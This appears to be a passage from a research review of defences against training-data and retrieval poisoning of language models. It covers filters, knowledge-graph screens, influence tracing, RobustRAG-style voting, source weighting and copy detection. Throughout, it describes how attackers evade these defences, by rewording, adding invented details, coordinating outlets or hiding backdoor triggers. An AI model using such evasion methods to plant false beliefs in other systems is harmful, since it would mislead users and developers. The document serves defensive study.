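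A scanner with written rules for recognising insecure code did better, catching 149 of the 240 and wrongly flagging 38, for an F1 of 0.70. The three models were small by current standards (the two better ones had around 220 million parameters), but the scanner's result doesn't depend on a model.

Other detectors have done no better on fluent text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three on a set of instructions and answers, 2% of which were planted. It ran each detector on the instructions, the answers and both together, and most of these nine tests found no planted examples. The attack aimed to extract private data rather than change beliefs, but its examples were ordinary, relevant text, like the examples a careful propagandist would write.

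*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter against planted examples that teach a model to refuse certain requests. The filter discards the training examples that the model predicts worst. When it discarded half of the data, it removed 48% of the planted examples, about as many as random deletion would.

Triggers can escape detection too. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test of both methods on the same kind of small photographs that Tran and colleagues used. Clustering caught none of the planted images when they made up 10% of the data. Spectral signatures scored 0.545 on a scale where random guessing would score 0.5, and the study gives no explanation for this second failure. The 2018 results are so far an unreliable guide even for backdoors.

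### Checking claims against a knowledge base

The code scanner succeeded because programmers had already written down what insecure code looks like. Alber, Oermann and colleagues, who planted vaccine misinformation in a training set, took a similar approach to medicine. They used a knowledge graph, a database of established links between things such as drugs, diseases and side effects. A program extracts the links stated in a passage and flags the passage if it can't find them in the database.

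According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The passages were models' answers, but a developer could run the same check on documents before training.

The screen would produce more false alarms per harmful passage caught in training data than in the test, because harmful passages are much rarer there. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 21% of the sound ones. At those rates, in a million training passages with 1,000 harmful ones, it would catch 919 and also flag about 211,000 sound passages. A developer might accept losing that share of sound passages from a small medical collection, but not from the whole web.

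Checking claims against a database suits medicine because experts have spent decades recording its terms and relationships, many medical claims can be reduced to a link between two things, and most of those links change slowly. Breaking news has none of these advantages. A new event is missing from every database, just as an invented one is, so a filter that rejected unlisted claims would remove the first accurate reports along with the false ones.

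Some misinformation also depends on wording that a simple lookup may miss. In the bushfire experiment, passages with the correct count of 24 people still taught models a false story because they described criminal charges as arrests for arson. A knowledge graph could catch this only if it recorded the legal difference. A graph built from Wikipedia would also inherit any false edits there.

### Attackers who adapt

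A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. The year after Tran and colleagues published their filtering method, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it against a backdoor whose planted images looked to the network like ordinary members of their class. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them planted, and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of image classes, it found none of the planted images, and at best it found about half, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

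Source lists are easier to evade, since an operator can register a new domain or get a claim into a mainstream outlet. A topic filter like TildeOpen's can't catch a claim on a subject it doesn't cover. A propagandist can evade a knowledge graph with statements that are true but selective, like the Hanover Institute's count of war crimes convictions.

A filter that catches a share r of the planted documents still forces the attacker to publish 1/(1 − r) times as many to get the same number through. The domain list caught 35%, so an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to publish about 385. At a catch rate of 91.9%, the attacker would have to publish about 3,100. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day could manage either number, but someone who has to write convincing pages by hand might not.

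Passing a filter also doesn't prove that data is safe. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that screened training data could still do harm.

### Tracing and removal

If a trained model gives a false answer, its developer may want to know which documents caused it. One way to define a document's influence is to compare the model with one trained on the same data without that document. In terms of Δ, the model's preference for the true answer over the false one, the influence of document d in training set D is

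$$I(d) = \Delta_{D \setminus \{d\}} - \Delta_{D}$$

A large positive value means that removing the document would strengthen the true answer. Nobody can retrain a large model once per document, so practical methods estimate this value. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) detects poisoning in summarisation models by searching for influential training samples. It describes this search as impractical for models trained on millions of samples, and offers a second test that needs only the finished model. The second test makes small changes to the input that preserve its meaning and measures how much the summaries deteriorate. A positive result suggests that someone has poisoned the model, but doesn't identify the documents responsible.

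Repetition makes tracing even harder. If 250 documents all contain the same falsehood, removing any one of them may barely change the model, so each appears harmless. A developer has to test them as a group, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained a model without a whole cluster of documents.

Provenance records are useful even though they can't establish whether a document is true. If investigators expose a network of sites two years after a model was trained, a developer who kept each document's address can find every training document from those sites. To find copies published elsewhere, the developer would have to search by wording.

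Dataset owners can also check whether a model has learned from their data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), the owner adds text that teaches a secret response to a secret prompt, then counts how many tokens of that response are among the model's top guesses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 by luck. If three out of five tokens are in the top 20, the probability that this happened by chance is below one in a billion. The test works only if the owner marked the data in advance, so it can't show whether a model learned from a propagandist's pages.

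Once a developer has found the planted text, the most reliable remedy is to train a new model without it, but this can take a lot of computation. Training the language model TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of GPU time, and the largest commercial models need far more. Chen and colleagues repaired a small classifier with less computation by giving the planted images their correct labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes over those images, compared with 80 passes over all the data to retrain from scratch. On test data containing both clean and poisoned images, error rates fell from about 33% to below 2%.

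Further training can reduce the effects of poisoning on a language model, so DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only fix is too strong. Ordinary post-training weakened planted preferences in some experiments, and Tian and Rizoiu suppressed planted answers in models from four families by training the models on true statements. But in one of their experiments, decisions that depended on those facts stayed wrong, so a developer who chooses this cheaper method over full retraining has to test such decisions as well as the answers.

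### The duty in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components. The article does not prescribe a method or specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand.

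The duty does not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions about politics or health, so Article 15 will not cover most of the systems that auditors have tested for propaganda.

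## Tests of defences at the moment of answering

Some defences work while the model answers, because filtering its training data can't stop it from finding a false page later. They limit the effect of any one document, favour some sources over others, or prepare the model for arguments and bad memories.

### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary retrieval system, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can change the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the software combines the answers.

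Suppose a user asks for the world's highest mountain, and an attacker has planted three of the ten retrieved passages, which name Mount Fuji. Everest wins a vote among the passages by seven to three. If the attacker plants six, Fuji wins by six to four.

This assumes that every honest passage contains the answer. When a passage doesn't, the model replies "I don't know" and the passage isn't counted in the vote. If only two of the seven honest passages mention Everest, the three planted ones win. The defence therefore needs an honest majority among the passages that answer the question, which is hard to get in a data void.

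As with partition aggregation, if the right answer to a multiple-choice question leads by more than k′ votes among the honest passages, k′ planted passages can't change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With one passage in ten planted, this guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from the rest. At the default settings, a keyword has to appear in only two of ten answers. Three planted passages could therefore get "Fuji" onto the list beside "Everest", and the model would have to choose between them without being told how many passages supported each. A higher threshold would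 exclude more planted keywords, but also more keywords from honest passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when given each passage separately.

For short written answers, the guarantee covered 26–38% of questions when one passage was planted and none when five were. Real attacks are usually weaker than the worst case. The false texts from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 37–80% of short-answer questions without the defence and on 3–15% with it.

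RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per answer as an ordinary system. Without an attack, its accuracy on short answers was mostly close to the ordinary system's and fell by at most 7 points. Quality dropped more on longer texts. Mistral's score for writing biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword version, which discards much of what the passages contain.

### Successors that use rank or reliability

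*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked search results. The main model then reads the chosen passages together, which loses less information than using keywords.

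The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. The attacks hid instructions in one of them, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts.

| Defence | Factual questions, no attack | Attack in top result | Attack in tenth result | Biography score, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 |

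ReliabilityRAG's main guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the number of passages is large, and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes.

For larger searches, the software repeatedly samples from 50 passages and picks higher-ranked ones more often. Accuracy held up fairly well even when 40% of the passages were planted, but those were the 20 lowest-ranked, which together have less than 4% of the total weight under the weights Shen and colleagues used. An attacker who adds a comment to a popular Reddit thread, as in the simulated attack on research agents, would benefit from the thread's high rank.

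Rank is only a rough guide to reliability. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability by asking many test questions and comparing the sources' answers. Every source starts with the same weight. The software takes a vote on each question, measures how often each source agrees with the winning answers, adjusts the weights, and repeats. If a source agrees a share w of the time and there are N sources, its weight becomes

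$$v = Nw - 1$$

With nine sources, a source that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets a weight of −0.1. In a test with seven adversarial sources, this method answered 55.2% of questions correctly, compared with 31.2% for an unweighted vote and 19.2% for RobustRAG.

Like the older technique for detecting copied sources, this method can miss a site that is accurate about everything except one lie.

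Other methods score reliability in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed score for its type of source, but the test collection had only 120 health documents. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score individual statements, so a false sentence on a reliable site can get a low score. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on three sets of questions, but the scoring model may not detect falsehoods about subjects it has never encountered.

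The software in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small groups of passages, without weighing sources, and looks for a tight cluster containing more than half of the groups. With a fifth of the retrieved texts planted, it answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 1%. The proof of its guarantee requires most groups to be free of planted text, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, which is less than half, so the guarantee fails.

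### A retest with different scoring

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a keyword defence adapted from RobustRAG; TrustRAG, which removes suspicious passages and compares the rest with the model's stored information; and an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. A small Llama 3 model was given five passages to answer from, and another model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

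With one planted passage, the warning raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. TrustRAG reduced endorsement to 11% on HotpotQA and 7% on Natural Questions. The keyword defence reduced it to 20% on Natural Questions but gave no clear benefit on HotpotQA, perhaps because it separates passages that the model needs to combine.

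TrustRAG also did well with five planted passages, when voting was unlikely to work. Endorsement of the planted answers was 10% on HotpotQA and 3% on Natural Questions, compared with 71% and 57% for the keyword defence on the same questions. TrustRAG relies on the model's own knowledge rather than on most retrieved passages being genuine, so it should be less useful for recent events and obscure subjects.

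The defences ranked differently depending on how answers were scored. Based on a search for the false answer's wording, TrustRAG appeared to have prevented 20 attacks on HotpotQA and caused 20 new failures. Dahal and Xiong then read those answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the answer mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it.

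### Hiding sites and labelling sources

A simpler approach is to exclude certain sites from search results. In GDI's test of this on Claude, the listed sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the exclusion and in one with it, so the exclusion worked as a filter. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a useful effect and could also have missed some harm.

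Even when a site is excluded, its claims can still reach the model through mainstream or official sites, where Tonneau and colleagues found most of the pages their domain list missed.

Labelling leaves the pages in place and shows the model where they come from. In the simulated network where one model spread false claims among five others, Yu and colleagues labelled all the original web pages as official. Acceptance of the claims fell only from 84.4% to 83.4%. This was a weak test because none of those pages mentioned the invented things, so none contradicted the claims. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance to 79.7%, a small benefit, whereas Dahal and Xiong's warning did harm.

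### Counting copies as one source

News outlets often draw on the same source without saying so. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from different outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

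| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4, 14 billion | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted copies as one source would accept three labelled copies about as often as one report, but none of the four models did. Llama and phi4 hardly reacted to the note labelling the reports as copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including true ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. Attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC didn't make any model more likely to accept the claims.

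Recognising a shared source may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models giving too much credit to several publications from the same medical trial. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling a model about sources had the side effect of slightly weakening the influence of documents that were not copies, by 0.04–0.12 in log-odds.

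Software can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which one model decided which claims another should learn. When the first model saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell by 10–24 percentage points, depending on the model. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

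The software found copies by comparing the wording of articles. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore also checked how many of an article's names, dates and numbers did not appear in an earlier one, since a rewrite usually adds few new ones. This caught 81–91% of the rewrites. When the rewriting model also invented a few details, the rate fell to 74%.

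With both checks running on real articles containing inserted claims, phi4 accepted 9% of copied lies and 14% of rewritten ones, down from 57–67%. It still accepted 34% of lies with invented details. The checks also missed most articles that real journalists had written from a shared source, and they can't detect separate outlets agreeing to tell the same lie.

### Who decides what is reliable

Any rule that favours agreement also penalises a source that is right before the others. If nine old pages say a medicine is safe and one new page reports its withdrawal, a majority vote rejects the new page just as it would reject a planted one. Metales and colleagues measured this effect for a rule that accepts a claim only when two apparently independent groups of reports support it. The rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four-fifths did.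 Such a rule would often reject a local newspaper's exclusive story.

Expert lists don't need agreement between sources, but someone has to compile them. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) rates news publications and lists those it considers high-risk. According to Wikiwand's *Global Disinformation Index*, technology companies that license the list help fund the organisation, and critics have accused it of political bias. The US government used an immigration policy to bar GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country, but a federal court has stayed the policy, according to GDI's website. NewsGuard also promotes filters that can "completely" clean infected models, according to its press release *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025). The company has an interest in this claim, which is much stronger than GDI's result for exclusion lists.

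These disputes don't show that the ratings are wrong, but if a few AI companies used the same list, a mistaken rating could remove a small publisher from most chatbots' answers at once. Publishers would need to know their ratings and be able to appeal them. Chatbots may already use a narrow range of sources. EU DisinfoLab describes a German test of 675 queries in which ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more on government and civil society sources. Claude also cited Pravda sites several times, so a narrow range of sources did not keep propaganda out.

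### Training models to accept good arguments

Source lists don't help when the user supplies the false claim. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) trained models both to keep a right answer under pressure and to give up a wrong one when corrected. They compared these models with others trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. Training to resist made models less likely to adopt misinformation or abandon an answer when challenged, but models trained only to resist also refused valid corrections.

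Which training is better depends on how often the model is challenged when its answer is right. Suppose a balanced model gives up 10% of right answers when challenged and corrects 60% of wrong ones, while a model trained only to resist gives up 2% and corrects 10%. If 80 of 100 challenges target right answers, the balanced model loses 8 right answers and corrects 12 wrong ones, while the resistant model loses 1.6 and corrects 2. If 95 target right answers, the balanced model loses 9.5 and corrects 3, while the resistant model loses 1.9 and corrects 0.5, so the resistant model does better. At these rates, the resistant model is better only when more than about 86% of challenges target right answers.

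This kind of training doesn't enable the model to identify who is speaking. An attacker can still try to make a false claim look like a well-supported correction, especially on subjects where the model has little information.

### Protecting stored memory

To protect an assistant's memory, designers can record where each entry came from, ask the user before saving it, or delete old entries.

**Recording the source** lets the software find and delete everything from a site that investigators later expose, as it does with training data. It may do less to protect the model before the site is exposed. The closest measurement is Metales and colleagues' test of notes in prompts, in which two of the four models hardly reacted when told that reports shared a source.

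When an AI system asks before storing a note, the user can easily reject a false one about their own preferences, or one that calls an unfamiliar company a trusted source. It is harder to judge a claim about medicine or to spot one planted sentence in a long summary. Users who get many such requests may also start approving them without reading them.

**Deleting old entries.** In the earlier example, a planted entry had a 3% chance of affecting any one conversation and a 78% chance of affecting at least one of 50. If the software deleted the entry after ten conversations, the second figure would fall to 26%. This estimate is calculated from the results of an attack, and a test of the defence would also have to count the useful memories lost. An attacker whose page is still online could plant the entry again.

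Blocking the original source is not enough, as the false claims in Yu and colleagues' simulated network outlasted the model that spread them.

### Attackers who know the defence

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a multi-layer defence that an attacker could defeat after only reading its specification. It also cites similar failures in older research, including ten detection methods that all failed once attackers designed inputs to evade them.

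Some retrieval defences have passed tougher tests. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested the RAGDefender filter against an attacker who planted twice as many passages and made them less alike to avoid detection. The filter still cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a filter that looks for passages receiving unusual amounts of the model's attention. Attacks designed against it succeeded up to 35% of the time, more often than ordinary attacks on the same filter but less often than attacks on an undefended system.

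The word "adaptive" can also describe a fairly weak test. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), GPT-4 or human annotators reworded the planted texts, and the defence remained effective. Rewording is a realistic way to evade a filter, but a determined attacker could also try many versions against the defence and keep the one that works best.

Detectors can fail even when an attacker doesn't try to evade them. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested relied on the passages' retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none that used five, because most of the passages it compared were then planted.

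| Defence | What the attacker must now do | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Plant enough passages to outvote the honest ones that answer the question | Proof covers any attack with a limited number of passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Get several agreeing passages into the results, preferably near the top | Proof under assumptions, plus tests that included an adaptive attacker |
| TrustRAG, in Dahal and Xiong's retest | Choose a subject the model knows little about | Existing *PoisonedRAG* texts, not adapted to the defence |
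| GDI's exclusion list | Publish on an unlisted site | Existing sites, with no attempt to evade the list |
| One report per group of copies | Add invented details or coordinate separate outlets | Both, and coordination defeated it |
| RAGDefender | Plant more passages that are less alike | Attacks adapted to the defence |
| Attention filter | Design text that attracts less attention | Attacks adapted to the defence |
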